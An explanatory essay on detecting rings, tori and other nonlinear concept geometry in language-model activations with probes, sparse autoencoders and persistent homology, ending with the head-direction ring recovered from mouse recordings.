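# Detecting circular and other nonlinear concept geometry in language model activations

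## Activations, directions and curved concepts

Concept geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges its internal states for the different values of a concept, such as the days of the week or the numbers up to 100. In language models, many concepts correspond to a single direction, and moving along it means more or less of the concept. Others have more complicated shapes. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a ring, and ages, temperatures and character counts arranged along curves. Neuroscientists had earlier used topology, the mathematics of holes and connectedness, to recover similar shapes from the firing of nerve cells, including a ring and a doughnut-shaped surface. Concept geometry also matters in practice because many tools for checking a model for deception or harmful intent look for single directions.

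### Activations and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 3,584 numbers, so the word "Monday" in a prompt becomes one point in a 3,584-dimensional space at layer 13 and another at layer 14.

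Each layer adds to the activation it receives rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as the token's starting vector plus the contributions so far from attention modules, which carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single token. In a simple case from *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026), Qwen has to name the larger of two numbers, and one attention head copies the first number and adds it to the activation of the second, so that a single vector carries both. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, so a concept may lie along any direction.

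Activations have thousands of dimensions, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most and keeps the first few. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) averaged the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 150 positions in a line of text, and six components held 95% of the variance among the averages. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that variance outside the top components should not be dismissed as noise, because a model may bend a set of points into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values distinguishable, and a plot of the top components hides that.

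A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing a concept beforehand. It is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. For example, one SAE on the small model Pythia-70M produced a direction that is active on words beginning with "w" (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

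A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the sum passes a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues labelled statements as true or false and fitted a linear classifier to the activations. After some preprocessing, the classifier was right on 94% of unambiguous test statements at layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B.

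Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to see how the output changes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, an SAE direction was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic amplified that direction, the model wrote more about the bridge.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes, SAEs and vector steering all rest on one assumption about activations, which Barez and colleagues write as

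h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the text at hand. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, anyone who has φ can measure the concept with the weighted sum φ·h and strengthen it by adding a multiple of φ to h. Both operations take very little compute compared with running the model, so the hypothesis appeals to people who want to monitor or correct a model while it is in use. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

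The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Such regularities were less consistent than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. They also describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling white pieces from black ones but 99% accurate when the labels changed to "mine" and "yours". A linear probe can thus fail because researchers chose the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can only be tested for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset, and I think the same is true of claims of curvature.

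The direction that measures a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, so a good probe may not be a good steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) illustrate this with a change of coordinates in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we stretch one axis of activation space by a factor of ten, a steering vector's component along that axis must grow tenfold to produce the same shift, while the matching probe weight must shrink tenfold to give the same score.

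### Rings and tori

The week shows where a single direction runs short. Put the days on a line from Monday to Sunday and the two ends lie farthest apart, although Sunday and Monday are neighbours. A ring removes the problem. Number the days k = 0 to 6, give each the angle a = 2πk/7, and place it at

(cos a, sin a).

Inside a model, the two coordinates scale two perpendicular vectors of equal length, u and v, so the weekday part of an activation is c + cos(a)·u + sin(a)·v, where c is the centre of the ring. The angle a alone fixes the position on the ring, even though the ring takes up two dimensions. Rings in real activations are lopsided, but a stretched or bent loop still counts as a ring if it closes without crossing itself.

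A torus has two angles that vary independently, and its simplest form uses four coordinates:

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b).

If a is the day of the week and b is the month, each of the 84 combinations has its own point on the surface. A doughnut shape is the same surface fitted into three dimensions, with a measured around the hole and b around the tube.

Two ring-shaped plots, one of the first two coordinates and one of the last two, do not establish that the points form a torus. If b always equals 2a, both plots still show rings, but the points lie on a single closed loop in the four-dimensional space. Persistent homology, which counts the holes in a cloud of points and records them in a barcode, can distinguish this loop from a torus.

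### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Papers call a ring "nonlinear" for different reasons, and the reasons have different consequences for anyone who builds a probe.

Sometimes "nonlinear" only means that a concept needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported that language models represent weekdays and months as circles. They explain in a footnote that these circles are linear in one sense, because they lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and nonlinear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension. They dispute the claim that every concept lies along a line, but not the claim that activations are sums of separate parts. Olah, in a response, thought the summing mattered far more. In his view, a representation is linear if concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by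 scaling, however many dimensions they have, and most existing methods would need little change if some concepts were circular.

Two one-dimensional concepts can be trivially combined into a two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude. To exclude such cases, they count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A ring is irreducible by this criterion because knowing cos a narrows sin a to two values. A torus with independent angles is reducible because it splits into two independent rings.

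"Nonlinear" can also refer to curvature. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, reserves "non-linear manifold" for a shape that is not itself a flat subspace. A ring qualifies even though it lies in a plane, because most points in the plane are not on the ring. On an ideal weekday ring of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and does not correspond to any particular day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B with weekdays, months, letters and ages. Steering in a straight line made the model's predictions jump between values that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept. Steering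 along a fitted curve moved the predictions through the neighbouring values in order. A straight line between two adjacent days stays closer to the ring, with its midpoint 0.90 from the centre. That may be why Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, saw smooth changes when they interpolated between Wednesday and Thursday.

Bhalla and colleagues also generalize the linear hypothesis to curved concepts. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few concept manifolds. A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, possibly curved set of activations on which position varies with the concept's value. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear hypothesis. Mathematicians define a manifold strictly as a smooth surface of fixed dimension. Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the term "partly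 convention" and "partly hope", and they adopt the strict definition as a working assumption that real activations may not satisfy.

In its most serious sense, "nonlinear" means that no linear readout can recover the information at all. For example, if a model stores two yes-or-no properties along perpendicular directions, the four possible combinations form the corners of a square. The XOR of the properties, which is true when exactly one of them is true, has the same value at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) traced XOR through a small transformer, the design that nearly all language models share. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the separate inputs but were at chance on their XOR. One layer later, they read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. So a network can convert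 such information into a linearly readable form when its task requires it, and Samuel Marks, cited in *Compressed Computation* (2025), observed that directions for the XOR of two features are common in trained models.

Crowding features into fewer dimensions produces the same effect. For example, a model can store two rarely active, non-negative quantities in one number as their difference, f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part for f₁ and the negative part for f₂ is almost always right, while the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to show how much depends on which decoders are allowed.

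The clearest case of nonlinear representation in trained networks comes from small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine tokens. In networks with 48 or 64 units, swapping the contents of linear subspaces never produced the intended sequence. Swaps that treated each position as a different magnitude, like the layers of an onion, worked 83% and 87% of the time. With 1,024 units the linear swaps worked every time, so limited space seems to be part of the reason the smaller networks used a nonlinear representation.

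The evidence is thinner for language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that only a small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of 72 combinations of model and task. But the linear methods it tried translate activations into output words, and a linear probe trained on the task might have done better. Work on deleting concepts gives at least a reason for caution. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes linear erasure methods as provable but incomplete, since a nonlinear readout may still find a concept that a linear one no longer can.

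Two linear probes can recover the angle a of a point on an ideal ring, one by reading cos a and the other by reading sin a, although no single weighted sum gives the angle itself. A successful linear probe also doesn't show that a concept lies on a line. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count with a linear regression that explained 98.5% of the variance, even though the counts lay on a twisting curve.

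### What to ask of a claimed shape

Whenever someone reports a ring, torus or curve in a brain or a network, we can ask whether the shape is there, whether the system uses it, and whether the points between the known values are meaningful.

A closed curve can pass through any seven points, so a round-looking plot is not enough evidence that activations represent the weekdays as a ring. The days should also appear in calendar order, and the same analysis should produce a worse ring on shuffled data.

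A model may not use a shape that its activations really form. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a representation has formed, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the activation and finding a matching change in the output. For example, Hindupur and colleagues show that two-digit numbers lie on a curve in Qwen, but when the model compares two of them it relies largely on one direction per number, and swapping values along those directions changes which number it picks. The model may still use the curve for other tasks, such as addition.

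It is easy to overlook whether a model produces activations between the known points, because the usual methods fill in the gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues, for instance, averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Such a curve can be fitted whether or not the model ever produces an activation between two days. Olah suggested a better test, which is to check whether "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, the ring behaves like a continuous scale of time. If nothing ever falls in the gaps, seven separate labels arranged in a circle would describe the data just as well.

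## How persistent homology detects rings and tori

Persistent homology can find a ring without a plot of the top components. It uses the distances between points to list the holes in the data and the range of scales over which each hole exists.

### From a cloud of points to a barcode

If a researcher collects one activation for each of several hundred prompts, the result is a finite set of separate points, which has no holes. Persistent homology therefore starts by joining nearby points. At a chosen scale t, it draws an edge between every two points whose distance is at most t. It fills in a triangle where three points are all within t of one another, a tetrahedron where four are, and so on for larger groups. The resulting shape is called the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t. Building it requires only the distances between pairs of points, which need not be straight-line distances. Some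 papers measure scale by the radius of a ball around each point, which halves every scale value.

Linear algebra then counts the components, loops and cavities in the complex, and these three counts are its Betti numbers. A component is a set of points connected by edges. A loop is a closed path of edges that the filled triangles do not cover, and a cavity is a hollow enclosed on all sides by triangles. A ring has Betti numbers (1,1,0) and a hollow sphere has (1,0,1). A torus has (1,2,1), with one loop for each of its angles and one cavity inside the tube. The earlier example of two angles with b = 2a has Betti numbers (1,1,0), so it is a ring, not a torus.

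No one knows the right scale beforehand. If t is too small, the complex is just separate points, and if t is too large, it is one solid piece. The method therefore raises t from zero and records the scale at which each hole appears (its birth) and fills in (its death). Each hole becomes a bar from birth to death, whose length is called its persistence, and the bars together make up the barcode. Accidental gaps between neighbouring points close soon after they open, while a hole through the whole cloud stays open much longer. For example, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, identified a torus in the activity of rat grid cells from four long bars: one component, two loops and one cavity.

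### Seven points on a circle

If seven points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the ideal weekday ring, neighbouring days are 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 apart. Days two steps apart are at distance 2 sin(2π/7) ≈ 1.56, and days three steps apart are at distance 2 sin(3π/7) ≈ 1.95. These are the only distances between the points, so the complex changes only three times.

Below 0.87, the seven days are separate components. At 0.87, seven edges join neighbouring days into a heptagon, so six of the seven component bars end and a loop bar begins. At 1.56, edges join days two steps apart, and a triangle fills in over every three consecutive days. These triangles form a band around the centre and leave the hole open. At 1.95, edges join every pair, all the remaining triangles fill in, and the loop bar ends with a length of 1.08.

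In a densely sampled circle, the loop appears at t close to zero, because neighbouring points nearly touch. It closes once three points that surround the centre are all within t of one another. On a full circle this first happens with an equilateral triangle, whose sides are √3 ≈ 1.73. Seven evenly spaced points contain no equilateral triangle, so their loop lasts until 1.95. *The Vietoris-Rips Complexes of a Circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) works out the shape of the complex for every set of points on a circle, and its theorem gives the values for evenly spaced points in this table.

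| Points on a circle of radius 1 | Component bars that end late | Loop appears | Loop closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, evenly spaced | 3, at 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 7, evenly spaced | 6, at 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 12, evenly spaced | 11, at 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Dense all the way round | none | near 0 | 1.73 |
| Dense, with one gap 0.87 wide | none | 0.87 | 1.73 |

All five have a long loop bar, so distinguishing seven separate clusters from a continuous ring also requires the loop's birth scale and the component bars. If 700 prompts, 100 for each weekday, produce one tight cluster of activations per day, 693 component bars end almost at once, six last until about 0.87, and the loop appears only then. If the 700 activations are instead spread evenly around the ring, every component bar but the permanent one ends at about 0.009, and the loop appears at the same scale. Both clues are necessary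 because an open arc whose ends come within 0.87 of each other (last row of the table) has a loop that appears at the same scale as the weekday loop, but none of its component bars ends at that scale.

The first row describes the square that two yes-or-no properties formed in the XOR example, provided the model stores both with equal strength. The barcode contains a loop bar whose death is 1.41 times its birth, although neither property is circular. Anyone who finds a loop among a handful of clusters should therefore first check whether a few linear features explain it.

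Large scales produce a different kind of artefact. Adamaszek and Adams proved that after the loop of a full circle closes, the complex takes the form of a three-dimensional sphere, then a five-dimensional one, and so on until it is solid. Twelve evenly spaced points, such as an ideal ring of months, have three cavities at scales between 1.73 and 1.93. A cavity bar is therefore evidence of a torus only if two loops are open at the same scales.

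### Deciding which bars count

Noisy data produce many loop bars, and someone has to decide which are long enough to matter. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, score the gap between the bars. If p₁ is the length of the longest loop bar and p₂ the length of the next, the score for a single ring is

(p₁ − p₂) / p₁,

which runs from 0 to 1. They set the score to zero if every bar dies before reaching 1.25 times its birth scale, because a few short-lived holes can otherwise produce a high score by accident. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* describes a related rule, the largest-gap heuristic, which sorts the bars by length and keeps those above the biggest drop.

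Such rules can disagree on small samples. Damrich and colleagues' formula gives the seven ideal weekdays a perfect score of 1, since they have only one loop bar and its death is 2.25 times its birth. *Subsampling, Aligning, and Averaging to Find Circular Coordinates in Recurrent Time Series* (Blumberg, Carrière and colleagues, 2024) mentions a different criterion, that the scale at which one reads off the loop should be much larger than the median distance from a point to its third-nearest neighbour. The weekdays fail this criterion because that distance is 1.56 and the loop dies at 1.95, so it doesn't exist at any much larger scale.

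A shuffle test compares the bars with those from shuffled data instead of relying on the rule of thumb. Gardner and colleagues shifted each nerve cell's firing times by a random amount, wrapping the end of the recording round to the beginning. This preserved each cell's pattern of activity but destroyed the coordination between cells. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. In an open arena, the four long bars from every group of cells they tested were longer than any bar from the shuffled data.

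Shuffling the weekday labels of the activations does not change the barcode, which depends only on the distances between points. A ring in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday and so on has the same barcode as one in calendar order. The closest counterpart to the test on nerve cells would be to permute each coordinate of the activations separately across prompts. But that removes every correlation between coordinates, so even a cloud with no ring might differ from its shuffled copies. Random clouds with the same means and covariances as the data would be a stricter comparison.

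Reference models can also serve as the baseline instead of shuffled data. *Calibrated Persistent Homology Tests for High-dimensional Collapse Detection* (Kalinowski, 2026) sets its cutoffs using a broad range of point clouds that do not concentrate near any lower-dimensional set. A cloud that exceeds the cutoff has probably collapsed onto something of lower dimension, which could be a ring but could also be a flat sheet or a curved surface.

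### From a loop to an angle

A barcode shows that a loop exists but not where each activation lies on it. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson showed how to find these positions in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (2009), using cohomology, the dual of homology. Homology describes a loop as a chain of edges around a hole, while cohomology assigns a number to every edge in the complex. We can read this number as the fraction of a full turn made by moving along that edge. The numbers must add up to 0 around any filled triangle and to 1 on a path that goes once around the hole.

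The weekdays show how this yields an angle. At a scale between 0.87 and 1.56, the complex is a heptagon. Put 1 on the edge from Sunday to Monday and 0 on the other six. The total is right, but the whole turn happens in one jump. To spread it out, choose a number f for each day and replace the value α on the edge from x to y with

α + f(y) − f(x).

The f terms cancel around the loop, so the total stays at 1. Least squares gives the f that minimizes the sum of the squared edge values. Here f = 0, 1/7, 2/7, …, 6/7 from Monday to Sunday. Every edge then has the value 1/7, and the sum of squares falls from 1 to 1/7. Multiplying f by 2π gives the angles 2πk/7 of the ideal ring without using any labels. The starting point and the direction of travel remain arbitrary.

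In practice, the software does the first step modulo a prime q and then converts the results to integers, so that q − 1 becomes −1, for example. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (Perea, 2018) also shows how to compute the coordinate from a small set of landmark points and extend it to any point close enough to one of them. The method requires the loop's birth scale to be less than half its death scale. The seven weekdays barely meet this condition, with a birth scale of 0.87 and half the death scale equal to 0.97. The four corners of a square do not meet it, since the corresponding values are 1.41 and 1.00.

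Perea's extension is convenient for Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test because a researcher could compute the coordinate from the seven weekdays and then apply it to the activation for that phrase. The resulting angle counts as evidence only if the activation lies near the ring, because the formula also assigns angles to points far from it.

Uneven sampling distorts the angles because crowded stretches of the ring contain more edges, and least squares makes the coordinate change less along them. If a dataset has many more prompts about Monday than about Thursday, the computed angles may be uneven even when the ring itself is not. Blumberg and colleagues correct for this by keeping each point with a probability inversely proportional to the local density. They repeat the sampling, compute a coordinate for each subsample, align the coordinates by rotating and reflecting them, and average the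 results.

The two loops of a torus can be described by more than one pair of coordinates. If the torus has angles a and b, the pair a and a + b describes its loops just as completely, but changing a alone then changes both coordinates. In *Toroidal Coordinates*, Scoccola, Gakhar and colleagues (2022) search whole-number combinations of the loops to find the coordinates that change as little as possible from point to point. On a simple torus, this favours a and b over a and a + b.

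### Matching the angle to a known variable

A smooth angle does not by itself identify the variable that a loop represents. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, July 2026) introduced CIRCOL, a method for finding which known variable, if any, explains a loop. For each candidate angle the user supplies, CIRCOL measures the change along every edge and computes how many times the candidate goes round as a point travels once around the loop. It also computes the candidate's energy, a weighted sum of squared changes that corrects for uneven sampling. It then selects the candidates with the lowest energy that together account for all the loops.

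On a noisy circle with true angle θ, the candidates θ, 2θ and 3θ wound around the circle once, twice and three times, as expected. The energies of 2θ and 3θ were about four and nine times that of θ, so CIRCOL selected θ. On a torus, it selected the two separate angles over combinations such as their sum. In simulations of ethanol molecules, it selected two bond rotations that explained the two loops in the data.

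The test most relevant to weekdays used recordings from the mouse brain. Grande and Meilă took seven head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction, and treated the order of their preferred directions as unknown. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 7!/(7·2) = 360 ways if rotations and reflections count as the same. CIRCOL identified the correct order from the shape of the neural activity alone. The days of the week also have 360 possible circular orders, so the same procedure could test whether calendar order explains a ring in activations better than the other 359.

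CIRCOL can also reject false loops. Grande and Meilă proved that a loop with no counterpart in the underlying shape has zero overlap with every smooth candidate angle. This holds only approximately in a real sample, and a genuine loop will also go unexplained if the candidates don't include the right variable. CIRCOL can therefore flag an unfamiliar ring in a language model, but a person still has to think of the concept behind it.

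### Why high dimensions hide the loop

The usual reason to trust a barcode is a stability theorem, which guarantees that moving the points slightly moves the ends of the bars only slightly. But in high dimensions, noise that is small in each coordinate moves the points a long way. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates displaces a point by about σ√d. With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the displacement is about 1.77, more than the radius of the ring.

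The effect on distances is easy to calculate. If two points are a distance δ apart before noise, their average squared distance afterwards is

δ² + 2σ²d.

On a ring of radius 1, the squared distance δ² between two points ranges from 0, when they coincide, to 4, when they are on opposite sides. In 50 dimensions with σ = 0.25, noise adds 6.25 to δ² on average, so typical distances range from 2.5 to 3.2 instead of from 0 to 2. If noise added the same amount for every pair, the loop would remain but its bar would be shorter. But the amount varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of at least 1.25, and this variation creates false loops that last about as long as the true one.

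Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1. In two dimensions, noise pushed some points into the middle, so the loop appeared at the usual scale but filled in at a smaller one. In 20 dimensions, noise pushed neighbouring points apart, so the loop appeared at a larger scale. In 50 dimensions, loops both appeared and filled in at larger scales, and with enough noise the true loop could not be distinguished from the false ones. The score for straight-line distances fell to zero at a noise level of about σ = 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, the loop became undetectable at around 30 dimensions.

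Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so noise of only 0.03 per coordinate would add about 6 to every squared distance on a ring of radius 1, although the added amount would vary by less than that from pair to pair. "Noise" here means everything in the activation apart from the weekday, including the topic of the prompt and the position of the word. Its strength probably differs between prompts, and this makes the problem worse, as *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) explains. Each point's noise adds a different amount to its squared distances, so points with little noise appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, even when they lie elsewhere on the ring.

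Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which the number of points stays fixed while the number of dimensions, d, grows without limit. They proved that the barcode of the noisy data does not converge to that of the clean data. The bars drift to ever larger scales, but for loops and cavities the error in their lengths stays bounded. The error instead grows with √d for the Čech complex, which fills in a group of points only if the balls around them share a common point. Seven points in thousands of dimensions are much closer to this extreme case than 10,000 prompts are.

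### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average over many prompts. If the noise is independent across prompts, the mean of 100 activations for Monday has a tenth of the noise of a single one. The means for the seven days may form a clear loop even when noise obscures it in the individual activations. But the means have late-ending component bars whether the individual activations form seven clusters or a continuous ring.

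PCA keeps the individual points and discards most of the dimensions. Gardner and colleagues reduced their recordings to six components before computing the barcode. Damrich and colleagues found that PCA can work as well as the best alternatives on a noisy circle, but only with roughly the right number of components, because too many let the noise back in and too few remove part of the shape. A torus in its simplest form needs four coordinates, so a search limited to the top two components cannot recover it. Hiraoka and colleagues proved that a normalized version of PCA keeps the bars from drifting without limit, but in their extreme case it does not restore the original barcode because noise still dominates the leading components.

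Damrich and colleagues recommend measuring distance by effective resistance or diffusion distance. Even when all distances have become similar, a point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from the same part of the ring, so both measures start by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours (k = 15 in one of their examples). Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a random walk along these links takes to get from one point to the other and back, with a correction for how many links each point has. Diffusion distance compares where two random walks, one from each point, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

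Effective resistance and diffusion distance both depend on all the routes between two points. Noise sometimes links two points on opposite sides of the ring, and one such link ruins the shortest-path distance by creating a shortcut across the hole. A random walker rarely takes that link, so it barely changes the other two measures.

In tests with a circle in 50 dimensions, effective resistance and diffusion distance still found the loop at noise levels where straight-line distance failed. They also worked in more than ten times as many dimensions before failing, and scored higher on six gene-expression datasets with known cycles. On a torus with 1,000 points, though, effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did worse. Both needed denser sampling to outperform it. Some long bars in the gene data corresponded to implausible loops, so Damrich and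 colleagues advise looking at the points that make up a loop before trusting it.

These measures, called spectral distances, could mislead on weekdays. If each day has 100 prompts in a tight cluster, the 15 nearest neighbours of every point belong to the same day. The links then form seven separate networks, so a random walk cannot get from Monday to Tuesday, and the ring disappears even without noise. A larger k would connect the days, but the new distances do not correspond to lengths in activation space, so a birth scale of 0.87 could no longer be read as one. Spectral distances suit rings that the data fill densely, but straight-line distances between cluster averages are safer when the data form a few separated clusters.

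*Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that topology is useful for high-dimensional data only when the data have a simple structure and the chosen distances preserve it.

### Computing cost

Persistent homology works from a table of distances between points, so the number of dimensions hardly affects how much computation it needs. The number of points matters much more. With 1,000 points there are about 500,000 possible edges, 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra. Finding loops requires the triangles, and finding cavities requires the tetrahedra as well.

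In the worst case, computing time grows as n⁶ for loops and n⁹ for cavities, where n is the number of points, so doubling the sample can multiply the time by 64 or 512. A torus also needs more points than a ring. At a spacing of 0.1, a ring of radius 1 needs about 63 points, while a torus formed from two such rings needs about 63², or nearly 4,000. Damrich and colleagues reduced datasets of more than 4,000 cells to 1,000 cells each, and Perea's landmarks also reduce the number of points.

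### Shapes without holes

A straight line, an open curve, a flat disc and a solid ball all have Betti numbers (1,0,0). Persistent homology cannot distinguish a concept that lies along a single direction from one that lies along a bent curve whose ends stay far apart, such as the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would detect a spherical surface, which encloses a cavity, but not a hemispherical one.

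If the ends of an open curve are close together, persistent homology can detect a loop that is not there, as with the arc in the table. Different shapes with holes can also share a barcode. A circle, a long thin ellipse and a knotted loop all have Betti numbers (1,1,0), and two linked rings have the same Betti numbers as two separate ones.

An empty barcode is weak evidence that a concept is linear, because the concept may lie on an open curve or noise may have hidden its loop. To find open curves, researchers have to fit them directly or measure how far the activations depart from a straight line.

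## The head-direction ring in the brain

Many animals have nerve cells that work together as a compass. Theorists argued in the 1990s that the joint activity of these cells should form a ring, and two decades later researchers used persistent homology to find one in recordings from mice. They could check the result against each animal's heading, which a camera had tracked.

### Head-direction cells and ring attractors

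A head-direction cell fires fastest at one heading, called its preferred direction. According to *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*, Ranck discovered these cells in rat cortex in the 1980s, and Taube described them in detail in two papers with Ranck in 1990. Preferred directions differ from cell to cell, so the pattern of firing across the cells gives the animal's heading, wherever it is standing. When an animal moves to a new setting, its cells' preferred directions shift together, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*.

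The ring attractor theory explains this by how the cells are connected. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and cells with different preferred directions inhibit one another. If the cells are arranged around a circle in order of preferred direction, their activity gathers into a single bump. Excitation within the bump sustains it when outside input stops, inhibition prevents a second bump, and turning signals move the bump around the circle. The network is called an attractor because activity that strays from the bump pattern returns to it. The cells need not form a physical ring in the tissue, since the circle describes their connections.

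To see why this predicts a loop, treat the firing rates of N cells as one point in N-dimensional space, just like an activation. If the rate of each cell depends only on the difference between the heading θ and its preferred direction φ, the point is

(f(θ − φ₁), f(θ − φ₂), …, f(θ − φ_N)).

After a full turn, every rate returns to its starting value, so the point traces a closed loop. If f is a constant plus a cosine, the loop is the flat ring c + cos(θ)·u + sin(θ)·v from the weekday example. Sharper tuning bends the loop into more dimensions. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov simulated head-direction cells that are silent for half of all headings. If many such cells are spread evenly around the circle, the flat ring accounts for only 72% of the variance, and two further dimensions account for another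 25%.

A loop in an awake animal is weak evidence for the theory, though. Any group of cells tuned to heading will produce one, even if the cells only relay a sensory signal. The theory also predicts that the loop persists without sensory input and that activity pushed off the loop returns to it.

### Recovering the ring from mouse recordings

The main recordings come from Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*. They placed electrodes in the anterodorsal nucleus of the mouse thalamus and in the postsubiculum, a region of cortex. Seven mice foraged in an open box for 30 to 45 minutes, with about two hours of sleep before and after.

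In 2019, a group based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin applied persistent homology to the thalamic cells. They included every recorded cell, whether or not it was tuned to heading. They counted each cell's spikes in one-second intervals and took the square root of each count to even out the variability. They reduced the data to ten dimensions with Isomap, a method designed to preserve distances measured along the cloud of points.

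In a 31-minute session from one mouse, the barcode had a single long loop bar and no sign of a torus. The loop appeared at a scale of about 16 and closed at about 43, a death-to-birth ratio of 2.7. For comparison, seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle, with no noise, have a ratio of 2.25. PCA often failed to show the ring.

The group turned the loop into an angle without using the tracked heading. They fitted a spline, in this case a closed chain of straight segments through 12 anchor points. A clustering algorithm placed the anchors in the cloud, and the group then moved them to minimize the distance from the data to the curve, with a penalty on the curve's length to prevent detours. They measured distance along the curve from an arbitrary starting point and rescaled it to run from 0 to 2π, which gave every point on the curve an angle. They then assigned each moment in the recording the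 angle of the nearest point on the curve.

Once the group had chosen the starting point and direction of travel to match the camera data, the angle followed the mouse's heading closely. Equal distances along the curve also corresponded to equal turns of the head, which the fitting procedure does not guarantee. A circuit that tracks heading by adding up turns needs this property, because the same turning signal has to produce the same change of angle whatever the current heading.

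The spline angle explained the cells' firing better than the heading tracked by camera did. In the same session, the variation that cells shared fell to 6% of its original size after the group removed the effect of the spline angle, and to 25% after they removed that of the tracked heading. I discount this comparison somewhat because the spline angle comes from the same spikes it is used to explain. Still, the 6% suggests that these cells carried little information besides one angle while the mouse was awake.

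The group plotted the data from all seven mice but limited most of the later analysis to three whose root-mean-square error was below 0.5 radians (about 29°). *A Topological Deep Learning Framework for Neural Spike Decoding* (2022) trained four kinds of neural network to predict the tracked heading in one of the same sessions, using 22 cells. Their average errors ranged from 11.5° to 18°. The two error measures are not directly comparable, but even decoders trained on the correct headings made substantial errors.

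### The ring during sleep

Comparing sleep with waking tests whether the ring depends on the senses. Peyrache and colleagues had already found that cells that fire together when a mouse is awake also fire together when it is asleep. The Austin group found that in REM sleep, the stage associated with dreaming, the barcode again had a long loop bar, and the ring nearly coincided with the waking one.

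The angle now wandered at random. In one mouse, its mean squared change grew by about 1.1 rad² per second, which corresponds to a typical shift of 27° in a fifth of a second. The angle did not settle at particular values, and activity that left the ring tended to return to it, as the attractor theory predicts.

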